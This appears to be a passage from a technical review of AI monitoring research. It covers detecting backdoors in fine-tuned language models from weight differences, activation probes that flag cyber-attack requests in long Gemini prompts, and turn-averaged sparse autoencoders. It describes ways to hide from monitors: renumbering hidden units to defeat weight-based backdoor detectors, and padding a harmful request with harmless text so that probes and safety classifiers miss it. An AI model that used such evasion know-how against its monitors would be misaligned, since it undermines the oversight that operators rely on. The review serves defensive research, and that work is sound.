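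The fingerprint also misses changes in the overall scale of the matrices it covers. Doubling every entry of W_Q in one layer doubles that layer's attention scores, so each token's attention becomes more concentrated. The singular values and eigenvalues double too, but scaling each list to length 1 removes the change.

### Predicting quality without data

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation is the best-known attempt to judge models from their spectra. It fits a power law, with density proportional to λ^(−α), to the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of a weight matrix W. A low α means a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest. In this theory, well-trained layers mostly have α between 2 and 6, a lower value suggests memorisation, and a higher one suggests too little training. Other researchers have since used α to decide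 how much of each layer to prune, where to add fine-tuning adapters and when to stop training.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, tested whether data-free metrics stay the same when a network's function does. Their first case uses ReLU layers, which set negative values to zero, so multiplying a layer's input by a positive number b multiplies its output by b. Multiplying one layer's weights by b and dividing the next layer's by b therefore leaves the network's output exactly the same, but it can make the first layer's norm arbitrarily large or small.

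Averaging the logarithm of the Frobenius or spectral norm over the layers cancels the effect of the rescaling, because one layer's logarithm rises by exactly as much as the other's falls. Mason-Williams and colleagues say that averaging over the layers doesn't help, which is wrong for these two measures. The rescaling also leaves ratios such as α and stable rank unchanged.

To test α, they replaced the weights of one layer at a time with untrained ones. Re-initialising a layer restores its values from before training, and re-randomising it draws new values from the same distribution. In 100 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, re-initialising the third, fourth or fifth layer reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points and left at least 96% of predictions unchanged, yet α often moved far outside the range from 2 to 6. Re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to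 about chance, and the α values had a similar spread.

In GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, α averages 4.0. Re-randomising the matrix that produces one layer's queries, keys and values gave that matrix an average α of 22.9, but lowered average next-token accuracy only from 43.9% to 43.6%. In the image classifier ResNet34, by contrast, 43% of re-randomised downsampling layers had an α in the good range, but re-randomising one such layer lowered accuracy from 73% to 16% on average.

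These replacements preserve the function only approximately, and less well in some models. In Pythia-1B, re-initialising the corresponding attention matrix lowered accuracy from 47.7% to 42.2%. The experiment also doesn't rule out that a high α after a reset correctly indicates an untrained layer, and that the mistake is to conclude that the model must be bad. However, α isn't reliable even for detecting untrained layers, since about 17% of freshly initialised 512-by-512 layers had values between 2 and 6.

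### Training the values and the vectors separately

Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained small networks while holding their singular values fixed. They found no meaningful difference in accuracy among spectra with α of 2 to 6, 10 to 12, or 18 to 20. But networks that started at the extreme, with α between 1 and 3, failed to learn. A matrix with one dominant singular value passes on little more than one direction of its input.

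In a further experiment, every singular value started at 1, and training could change only some of the three factors of each weight matrix:

| Factors that training could change | Test accuracy | Final α |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values only | 37.2% | 10.2 |
| Output directions (U) only | 93.2% | about 100,000 |
| Input directions (V) only | 94.9% | about 100,000 |
| U and V | 95.5% | about 100,000 |
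| U and singular values | 96.5% | 26.2 |
| V and singular values | 97.4% | 33.3 |
| All three | 97.5% | 34.5 |

The networks in which only U and V were trained reached 95.5% while their singular values stayed fixed, so no summary of those values could have tracked their improvement. The worst network had the α closest to the supposedly good range.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the singular values. A 512-by-512 layer has only 512 of them, whereas U and V can each vary in 130,816 independent ways. The network that trained only singular values was also still improving when training stopped. The experiment shows that a network can perform well without changing its singular values, but it's weaker evidence about how much they contribute to learning in general.

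*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) compared the query, key and value matrices of language models before and after fine-tuning. Plots of their singular values were almost indistinguishable, but the singular vectors had rotated. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), restoring earlier singular vectors changed performance much more than restoring earlier singular values. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that penalising rotation of the leading singular vectors helps a model learn mathematical reasoning with less damage to its other abilities. An auditor who compared only singular values before and after fine-tuning could therefore miss most of what fine-tuning did.

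### The size of a change and its content

If the original model is available, it is better to subtract its weights first and analyse the difference, ΔW. Suppose fine-tuning adds σuvᵀ to a matrix. Whenever the pattern v appears in the matrix's input, the matrix now adds an extra component along u to its output. ΔW has the same single nonzero singular value, σ, whether u leads the model to mention whales, which is odd but harmless, or to comply with dangerous requests, which is a serious backdoor.

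Statistics of singular values can still help detect backdoors that differ from ordinary fine-tuning in size or concentration. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector for LoRA adapters, which fine-tune a model by adding a product of two thin matrices to its frozen weights. For each of four attention matrices, the detector uses the largest singular value, the overall norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the shares, and one statistic of the individual entries. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple norms of the update perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones.

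That result covers adapters the researchers trained themselves. A norm measures how much fine-tuning changed the weights, and that change also depends on the learning rate, the amount of data and the task. A clean adapter trained for longer could have the same norm as a backdoored one.

Results are less encouraging for gradients, the weight changes computed from a batch of training data. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether their singular values could separate clean instruction data from data with shuffled answers, mismatched content or altered formats. Effective rank and the sum of the singular values had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.59 on three models, which is close to chance. On a naturally occurring collection of poor data, spectral statistics separated good from bad perfectly, but only because they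 tracked response length.

A score based on the gradient's direction did better, at 0.79, 0.58 and 0.67, mostly because it detected changes of format. Its average similarity to the correct task fell from 0.978 to 0.365 when the format changed, but only to 0.971 when the answers were shuffled. Direction contains information that the spectrum lacks, but this score hardly measures whether the answers are right.

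### Reading the vectors

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) monitored activations along the leading singular vectors of ΔW. An unusually strong activation along one of these vectors suggests the model is using something it learned in fine-tuning. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), this method flagged 56% to 100% of backdoor prompts with at most 1% false positives. But this kind of monitor can flag a behaviour only once it occurs in the text being processed.

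Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the vectors into words instead. They took the matrices that write a layer's results to the residual stream and kept the four leading output directions of each ΔW. A matrix fitted in advance approximates the remaining layers' effect on each direction, and the model's output layer then scores every token in the vocabulary. For a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales, "whale" should rank near the top. In 11 of 12 settings, all on one model with 4 billion parameters, the top ten included a word naming the hidden behaviour, which the singular values of the same matrices couldn't have supplied.

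The ranking measures how visible a known backdoor is, but it isn't a finished detector because a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for. Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for triggers using the input directions of matrices that read from the residual stream. The trigger ranked first or second for some backdoors, but it ranked just as high in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. These directions therefore show what the model learned to recognise, whether or not recognising it sets off a bad behaviour.

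In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of the weight changes in a 270-million-parameter model. The backdoor made generated code send web requests to the wrong host. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the backdoor.

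Only half of that page came from singular vectors. In three development models, the leading 16 vectors accounted for 15% to 19% of the squared change in a typical layer's MLP (feed-forward) output matrix, and the main directions showed both the old and the new host ending in only 10 of 17 backdoored models. Bulut therefore added a table based on the complete change to the last layer's MLP. The reviewer also found none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters from the weights, but found 41 of them by comparing the two models' outputs on six example tasks.

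Weight differences can expose backdoors that comparisons of outputs or activations on ordinary text miss. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained some models to behave like the original on every prompt without the trigger. This pushed the hidden behaviour far down the rankings those comparisons produced, but it barely affected the team's best weight-based method.

Renumbering the hidden units had the opposite effect, defeating the weight-based methods but not the others. For example, swapping the two hidden units that feed into diag(3, 1) turns it into the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0). If the rest of the layer is reordered to match, the network's function is unchanged, and both matrices have singular values 3 and 1. But their difference has a singular value of 4.47, larger than any in the original matrix. The singular values of the difference therefore depend on how the units are numbered,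 and a small backdoor would be hard to find in such a large difference. An auditor could probably undo simple renumbering by matching each unit with its closest counterpart, since fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little.

### Networks that read other networks

Another remedy is to learn the summary with a permutation-invariant weight-space network, which takes another network's weights as input and gives the same output however that network's hidden neurons are ordered. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) proves that the leading designs, with one exception, can approximate the same set of functions. It also proves that these designs cannot distinguish some pairs of networks that differ by more than the order of their hidden neurons.

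A small example of such a pair has two hidden layers of four neurons. Every neuron has the same bias, all the weights into the first hidden layer are equal, and so are all the weights out of the second. The two networks differ only in the matrix between the hidden layers:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
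| Row 4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

Every neuron has two links to the other hidden layer, so a method that describes neurons by their neighbours, and those neighbours by theirs, finds no difference between the two matrices. But the singular values are 2, 1.41, 1.41 and 0 for the first matrix, and 2, 2, 0 and 0 for the second.

Here the spectrum is the more sensitive summary, but the two networks give the same output for every input. Dayan and colleagues proved that, for the fully connected networks they studied, two sets of weights always compute the same function if no network of these designs can distinguish them. The lost information therefore affects questions about the weights themselves, such as their rank, but not questions about behaviour.

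Even this loss disappears if the biases within each hidden layer are all different, because each neuron can then be identified by its bias. Ordinary training almost always produces distinct biases, but ties become more likely when heavy quantisation rounds the weights and biases to a few possible values.

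## Misuse detectors that pool activations over a long prompt

A company that serves a model to the public has to judge prompts as they arrive. Having a second language model read every prompt can double the running cost. A probe adds very little, because the served model has already computed the activations that the probe reads. But a prompt has one activation per token, and the company needs one decision per prompt, so the probe has to pool those activations. How it pools them matters more as prompts get longer.

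The most detailed public evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

### Short prompts for training, long ones for testing

The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model. Kramár and colleagues trained them on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts (each under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. They left out long prompts because a single one can produce a million activation vectors.

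The long test prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The researchers made the 812 harmless ones by combining ordinary coding questions with related code repositories, and these prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks in a similar way from harmful requests. The paper gives two counts for these attacks, 1,718 and 436, but the test probably used 231, because every miss rate it reports for a probe trained only on short prompts is a multiple of 1/231.

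The researchers chose each probe's threshold τ to minimise a weighted error on separate validation data, which consisted of short attacks and short harmless prompts:

error(τ) = [50 × (false positive rate) + 5 × (false negative rate)] / 55.

One extra percentage point of false alarms is weighted as heavily as ten extra points of missed attacks because attacks are rare in real traffic. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They used no long prompts to set the threshold or select the probes.

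### Four formulas

Let x_j be the activation of token j in a prompt of n tokens. The mean-pooled linear probe gives each token the score w·x_j, where w is a learned list of weights, and averages the scores:

mean = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j.

The other designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, which produces a shorter vector y_j. An attention probe learns two more vectors, q and v. The product v·y_j is the token's score, and q·y_j determines how much that score counts:

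attention = Σ_j a_j (v·y_j), where a_j = exp(q·y_j) / Σ_i exp(q·y_i).

The weights a_j add up to 1. A probe can have several such heads, each with its own q and v, and it sums their outputs. Each head still reduces the text to one weighted average, although EleutherAI, a research group, presents attention probes as a way to avoid pooling.

A hard maximum keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head:

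maximum = max_j v·y_j.

The rolling-window probe takes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest of these averages:

rolling = max_t [Σ_j a_j (v·y_j) / Σ_j a_j], with j running from t − 9 to t.

Attention pooling, like the mean and the maximum, gives the same result when the activations are reordered. The rolling-window probe can give a different result, because each window's average depends on which tokens are next to each other.

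### Missed attacks and false alarms

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Hard maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Hard maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
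| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

On long prompts, the mean-pooled probe flagged 0.87% of attacks and 0.5% of harmless prompts, so it barely distinguished the two. The attention probe did a little better but still missed nearly nine in ten long attacks.

Suppose ordinary tokens score zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a harmful request adds 8 to the scores of ten tokens. This raises the mean score by 80/100 = 0.8 in a 100-token prompt, but only by 80/900,000, or about 0.00009, in a 900,000-token prompt. A threshold of 0.4 would work well for the short prompts, but each of the ten tokens would have to score 36,000 for the long prompt to reach it.

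Lowering the threshold for long prompts recovers only part of the loss. If ordinary tokens' scores are independent, an attack raises the prompt's mean score by 8 standard deviations of an ordinary prompt's mean at 100 tokens, but by only 0.08 at 900,000. At that length, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts would catch about 1.25% of attacks. Real code bases also differ in their average score, and if that average varies by even 0.01 between them, the shift falls to less than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

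Another result in the same study suggests that the token scores still contained the signal. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe with mean pooling. At test time, they replaced the mean with a running average that halves the influence of older tokens at each step, and used its highest value. This version missed only 1.73% of long attacks, but it also flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

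### The price of a maximum

A maximum avoids dilution because low-scoring tokens can't lower it. But each additional token gives a harmless prompt another chance to score high. Among 100 independent ordinary scores, the largest is typically about 2.5, and among 900,000 it is about 4.8. A threshold of 4 would flag 0.3% of harmless 100-token prompts but practically every harmless 900,000-token prompt, since nearly 30 tokens in each long prompt would exceed it. Keeping false alarms to 1% of these long prompts would require a threshold that only about one ordinary token in 90 million exceeds.

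*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in a language model's own attention, where the highest score among irrelevant items rises with their number. In the paper's simplified model, accuracy holds only if the relevant item's lead grows at least in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of that number.

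The hard-maximum probe with 20 heads missed none of the long attacks, but it flagged 667 of the 812 harmless long prompts. If false spikes occur independently, one every 520,000 tokens would be enough to produce that rate. Spikes this rare hardly ever appear in the short validation prompts, so validation gave little sign of the problem.

For a company, the tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one long prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million long prompts, the rolling-window probe would catch about 97 of the 100 attacks and raise about 12,300 false alarms. The 20-head maximum would catch all 100 and raise about 821,000. Even with the rolling-window probe, fewer than 1% of flagged prompts would be attacks, so a company could use it to select prompts for closer review but hardly to block users automatically.

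Google's researchers tested such an arrangement, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash reads only the prompts on which the probe is uncertain. Referring about 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide. Gemini can't catch an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because it never receives that prompt. If the probe mean-pools activations, most long attacks might never reach Gemini.

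Averaging within a window reduces the effect of isolated spikes, and because the window stays the same size however long the prompt is, the rolling-window probe avoids most of the dilution. But it takes the maximum over about 900,000 windows, so longer prompts still increase the chance of a false alarm. The balance between false alarms and missed attacks can also shift. When the researchers gave each missed attack one-fifth as much weight in choosing the probe and its threshold, the same design flagged only 0.37% of harmless long prompts but missed 9.96% of long attacks.

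Small differences between the better probes mean little. The rolling-window probe's 3.03% miss rate is probably 7 missed attacks out of 231, and using a hard maximum at test time instead of the rolling one reduced that to 4. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe after comparing test results, which may make its reported error rate slightly too low. Handling long prompts well doesn't help with every kind of attack, since the probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn ones.

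### Training or form

The attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks mainly because it was trained on short prompts, not because it pools activations with a weighted average. When training included long prompts, the same design missed only 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of harmless prompts. These rates don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 231 or 812, so the researchers probably tested this probe on a different set, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

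The softmax formula shows how training could make this difference. Suppose ten tokens have a value of q·y that is b higher than that of all the others. Their combined share of the attention is

10e^b / (10e^b + n − 10).

With a gap of b = 5, the ten tokens receive 94% of the attention in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.16% in one of 900,000. Training on short prompts does little to push the gap higher. But the gap needed to give the ten tokens half of the attention grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, from 2.2 at 100 tokens to 11.4 at 900,000. Training on long examples can produce a gap that large, and can also reduce the attention the probe gives to harmless tokens that look suspicious.

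This training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, since the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory and the researchers had to build a system to move them in and out. That might be reasonable for one small probe, but it is much harder to justify for an automated search like the one in the same study, which tried about 2,500 designs. The best design from that search missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts. Its final training used only short prompts, but the search had used some long ones to score candidates.

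Kramár and colleagues report no mean-pooled probe trained on long prompts, so their data don't show whether long training examples would make a plain mean work too. Their linear probe may also have been weaker than necessary. On public datasets, its median AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.95 for logistic regression in earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes.

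A linear mean probe outputs w multiplied by the average activation, and training can change only w. Training would have to find a direction along which hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens average to almost exactly the same value in every prompt, while a few harmful tokens have clearly different values. Unlike an attention probe, a linear mean probe can't ignore more of the prompt as it gets longer. The harmful tokens still shift the average, so their signal is diluted rather than removed by construction, but at 900,000 tokens the difference may not matter in practice.

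A single harmful token can change the mean more if a nonlinear network scores the tokens first. The network could give that token a score of a million, which would raise the mean of 900,000 tokens by about 1.1. But then one false score of that size would be enough to flag a harmless prompt, so the probe would have the same weakness as one that takes the maximum.

A better threshold may help somewhat with moderately longer texts. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a mean-pooled detector with a recalibrated threshold kept flagging harmful prompts as they got longer. But the harmless text in those prompts also scored above the threshold, so this doesn't show that the mean still reflected the harmful part.

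*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) offers evidence that detection in long prompts depends on both the reference examples and the pooling method. kNNGuard needs no training because it compares a prompt's activations with those of labelled reference examples. Adding long reference examples substantially improved its detection of harmful content in medium and long prompts without making it worse on short ones. On one moderation dataset, sampling activations every 256 tokens gave the best results for long prompts.

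Dilution can also affect detectors that read the text, even though they use no pooling formula chosen by an analyst. *LongGuard* (2026) tested language models built to classify unsafe content. They caught 76.04% of unsafe texts at about 250 tokens, but only 25.10% at 32,000 tokens when harmless text was added to reach that length. When the unsafe passage was repeated to fill the same length instead, they still caught about 67%, so most of the decline came from dilution rather than length itself. In Google's test, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% and 6.06%, so a sufficiently capable model can avoid the problem.

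### When only the last token differs

In one special case, the effect of averaging has an exact formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave language models a claim followed by "Is this claim true?" and then either "Yes" or "No". Because of the causal mask, the two versions have identical activations everywhere except at the final token. If each version has L tokens and h is the final activation, the difference between their means is

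(h_Yes − h_No) / L.

Gorbett and colleagues checked this on 5,030 claims. The difference between the final activations equaled the difference between the means multiplied by the number of tokens, with an average error of 0.002. Averaging had therefore only divided the final difference by the number of tokens.

Averaging divides by the number of tokens, which was typically under 20 for short factual statements and about 195 for film reviews. A decision boundary fitted to one dataset was therefore in the wrong place for the other. If every example were divided by the same number, a classifier could compensate by learning larger weights. Reading the final token instead of the mean reduced the rate at which probes on two different models both accepted the same false claim, from 11.0% to 9.1% with one type of probe and from 12.2% to 8.8% with another.

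They say the improvement grows with claim length, but the evidence is mixed. The largest reduction they mention, nine percentage points, was on a dataset whose claims have a median length of 58 tokens, well below the film reviews' median of 187. That dataset also has only 277 claims, so chance may have played a part.

Multiplying by L, the number of tokens, would completely reverse this loss in the Yes/No experiment, because both versions share every earlier token and the random variation in those tokens' scores cancels exactly. The same correction doesn't work for a misuse detector, which has no matching harmless prompt to subtract. Multiplying its mean by L gives a total that also includes the random variation of some 900,000 ordinary scores.

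### Pooling and the property to detect

Averaging works much better when the evidence is spread throughout the text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They tried six pooling methods on Llama-3.3-70B. Attention pooling, the plain mean and an average weighted by the tokens' scores did best and differed only slightly. With few training examples, the mean did best.

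McKenzie and colleagues suggest that these methods did well because whether a situation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. The hard maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close to them only on a set of medical texts, perhaps because particular words matter more there. These conversations were also short, averaging about 300 tokens by a later estimate, so averaging did little to dilute the signal.

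The later estimate comes from *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* by He, Sel and colleagues (2026), who studied exchanges about chemical and biological weapons that averaged about 3,000 tokens. Legitimate scientific discussions use many of the same technical terms as harmful requests, so pooling methods that emphasise the highest scores can flag them because of a few words. To reduce these false alarms, He and colleagues average the scores in every window of 16 tokens and then take the mean of the eight highest averages. For harmless training examples, they also penalise scores that vary sharply between suspicious windows.

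A harmless text might have one token that scores 8, and a harmful text might have 16 consecutive tokens that score 2, with all other tokens scoring zero. A hard maximum gives 8 and 2, so it ranks the harmless text as more harmful. The window method gives 0.5 and 1.75, which ranks them correctly. But the eight highest-scoring windows aren't necessarily separate evidence, because neighbouring windows overlap. A single token appears in 16 windows, so one extreme enough score could raise all eight.

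The complete method increased the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false alarm rate by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes. On the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues, its score on an AUROC measure that emphasises low false alarm rates was at most 1.1% above that of the closest earlier method and up to 1.4% below the best. The advantage of looking for sustained local evidence therefore seems to depend on the task, though the difference in conversation length may contribute.

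Reading only the last token has an equally mixed record. It consistently did poorly for McKenzie and colleagues. But in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), it separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than maximum pooling in all three models tested. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on a single model and found that the best choice depended on both the behaviour and the dataset.

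Bajwa and Poesio also found a source of dilution unrelated to the user's text. In the high-stakes training data, 53% of the tokens in an example were formatting markers identical for both classes. If the activations at these markers hardly differ between classes, including them shrinks the difference between the class means by about half. They excluded the markers before pooling, which is much easier than designing a new probe.

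Some signals consist of how different parts of the activations vary together. Suppose one text has two tokens with activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both have a mean of (0, 0). Averaging the product of the two coordinates gives 1 for the first text and −1 for the second. Covariance pooling generalises this with two learned matrices, L and R, that select combinations of coordinates:

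covariance = (1/n) Σ_j (Lᵀx_j)(Rᵀx_j)ᵀ.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports that covariance probes strongly outperformed mean pooling on models trained on DNA. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, used covariance probes to predict whether a language model's forecasts would turn out correct. On their main model, these probes ranked forecasts about as well as attention probes and gave probabilities closer to the actual success rates. Results were mixed on two other models. On the first, the covariance probe ranked forecasts best, with an AUROC of 0.790 against 0.768 for a mean-pooled probe. On the second, the researchers chose an attention probe as their main probe, though a linear probe was slightly better calibrated.

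Covariance pooling has its own invariance, because replacing a token's activation x_j with −x_j leaves every product unchanged. A text made of the activation (1, 0) therefore gets the same result as one made of (−1, 0), although their means are opposite. This matters less if some coordinate stays nearly constant across tokens, since multiplying the others by it preserves their signs. The formula also still divides by the number of tokens. Der, Kamath and Thompson do the same in *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, where they train sparse features on the average over a conversational turn.

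## Sparse features trained on the average of a whole conversational turn

Averaging makes misuse probes unreliable on long prompts because it dilutes the few tokens that matter. But an auditor reading a finished conversation often has too much detail. An ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes every token separately, so with 128 active features per token, a 180-token answer produces about 23,000 feature activations. Many of these concern only punctuation, grammar or the word at that position.

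Der and colleagues, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, averaged the activations over a whole turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the average. A turn then has about 128 active features, whether it is 180 tokens long or 30,000.

### The mean and the deviations

Let x_t be the activation of token t in a turn of T tokens, and let x̄ be the mean of these activations. Each activation is then the mean plus a deviation:

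x_t = x̄ + d_t, where the deviations d_t add up to zero.

A turn-averaged autoencoder receives only x̄, the mean of the activations over the turn's T tokens. If a property adds s to the activations along one direction on m of those tokens, it adds ms/T to the mean. In a 200-token answer, a formal tone that affects every token keeps its full strength in the mean, while a wrong digit that affects one token keeps 1/200 of its strength.

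Averaging also changes which features survive the limit on active features. Take three tokens and four features whose directions are at right angles:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Feature D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Token 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An autoencoder that keeps one feature per token keeps A, B and C in turn. It drops D, which is present in all three tokens, and no pooling of the three results can recover it. An autoencoder that keeps one feature of the tokens' mean keeps D. Someone who reads only the sparse features will therefore see D only if they come from the mean, even though the mean is the cruder summary.

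### Two tests with opposite winners

Der and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the assistant's turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The activations came from layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, about 70% of the way through the model. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, with 128 active on average.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a summary with 24 fields, such as topic, tone, persona and intent, for each of 2,000 turns outside the training data. In the discrimination test, Sonnet received descriptions of a turn's features and had to pick the matching turn from ten candidates. In the coverage test, it received the summary and two lists of features, and chose the list that described the turn more completely. To get one list per turn from the per-token autoencoder, the researchers took either the maximum or the sum of each feature's activations over the turn.

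| Features | Right turn picked from ten | Coverage comparisons won | Average rank among five lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 |
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 |

Per-token features with max pooling do best at discrimination because one unusual word is often enough to identify a turn. But for document search, *Latent Terms* (2026) favours the sum over the maximum, because repeated weak activations also count as evidence.

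Picking the right turn 73.9% of the time is far better than the 10% expected from guessing. But the nine wrong candidates were random turns, so the topic alone would often be enough to identify the right one. Using only the averages, it would be much harder to distinguish two versions of the same medical answer, one with a dangerous dose.

The 87.9% coverage result is an average over four alternatives, two of which came from a weaker design. Against per-token features with max pooling, turn-averaged features won 79.7% of the time. Sonnet was also instructed not to quote or paraphrase the text in its summaries, so the test rewards the broad description that averaging is meant to produce and could give little credit to a feature for a rare but important word.

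The size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge and on whether the researchers wrote the start of its answer, a common way to get output in a fixed format. When they did this for Sonnet, it preferred turn-averaged features 49.1% of the time, which is no better than chance. When they didn't, it preferred them 83.1% of the time in the same check. Another Claude model, Haiku 4.5, showed the opposite pattern, with 82.7% when they started its answer and 62.7% when they didn't. A measure that needed no judge, based on the similarity between feature descriptions and summary fields, scored turn-averaged features only slightly higher than summed per-token features (0.663 versus 0.647), and it still relied on descriptions written by a language model.

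The loss from averaging is clearest when the turn-averaged autoencoder reconstructs single tokens. Its normalised error is 1.799, compared with 0.162 for the per-token autoencoder and 1 for predicting zero every time. Returning the turn's exact mean for every token would score at most 1, because the squared lengths of the activations add up to T‖x̄‖² + Σ‖d_t‖², where T is the number of tokens, x̄ is the mean and d_t is each token's deviation from it, and the error would be only the second term. So the turn-averaged autoencoder does worse than it would by only leaving out the deviations. Token-level detail probably activates its turn-level features incorrectly.

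### A wrong answer and a jailbreak

A user asked the model for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. It answered 95, but the correct answer is 88. The strongest per-token features concerned digits, place values and arithmetic. The turn-averaged features included one described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and another for confidently stating wrong facts.

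This looks like a warning sign that was hard to spot in the per-token list. But the feature could be responding to this type of puzzle, which chatbots often get wrong, rather than to the mistake itself. Changing the answer to 88 would help distinguish these explanations. If the feature stayed equally active, it would not be much use for catching errors.

The other example is a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refuses a request, then complies, and finally produces repetitive nonsense. Der and colleagues built an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the output. They used separate autoencoders at four layers and gave each feature one node per turn instead of one per token. Even so, the graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million links. Automatic pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 links. They then selected a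 readable part by hand.

In that part, the repetition traces back to a feature for jailbreak prompts, which try to override a model's safety rules. That feature traces back to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The corresponding per-token graph has no feature specifically for adversarial prompts. Its links lead to features for things such as chemical names and JSON, a data format.

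However, per-token autoencoders can learn features for jailbreaks. When the researchers compared answers written under harmful and harmless instructions, the per-token feature that best distinguished the harmful ones was for jailbroken personas giving dangerous instructions. This feature came from a different dictionary, at layer 19. In the 14-turn conversation, the dictionaries may have lacked such a feature, or it may have been active on some tokens but too weakly to make the list for its turn.

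The turn-averaged graph is easier to read but less faithful to the model. In 300 conversations, the researchers changed one feature at a time and measured the effect on another. The estimated links nearly always had the right sign, but their sizes matched the measured effects less closely for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones. Turn-averaged features also accounted for less of the model's computation.

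Der and colleagues chose both examples by hand, and less favourable ones exist. When they instructed the model to invent facts, the turn-averaged feature that increased most was for declining to predict uncertain events, which is almost the opposite behaviour. The top per-token feature was closer to the instructed behaviour, as it was for connecting words in fabricated factual narratives.

### Features drawn at random

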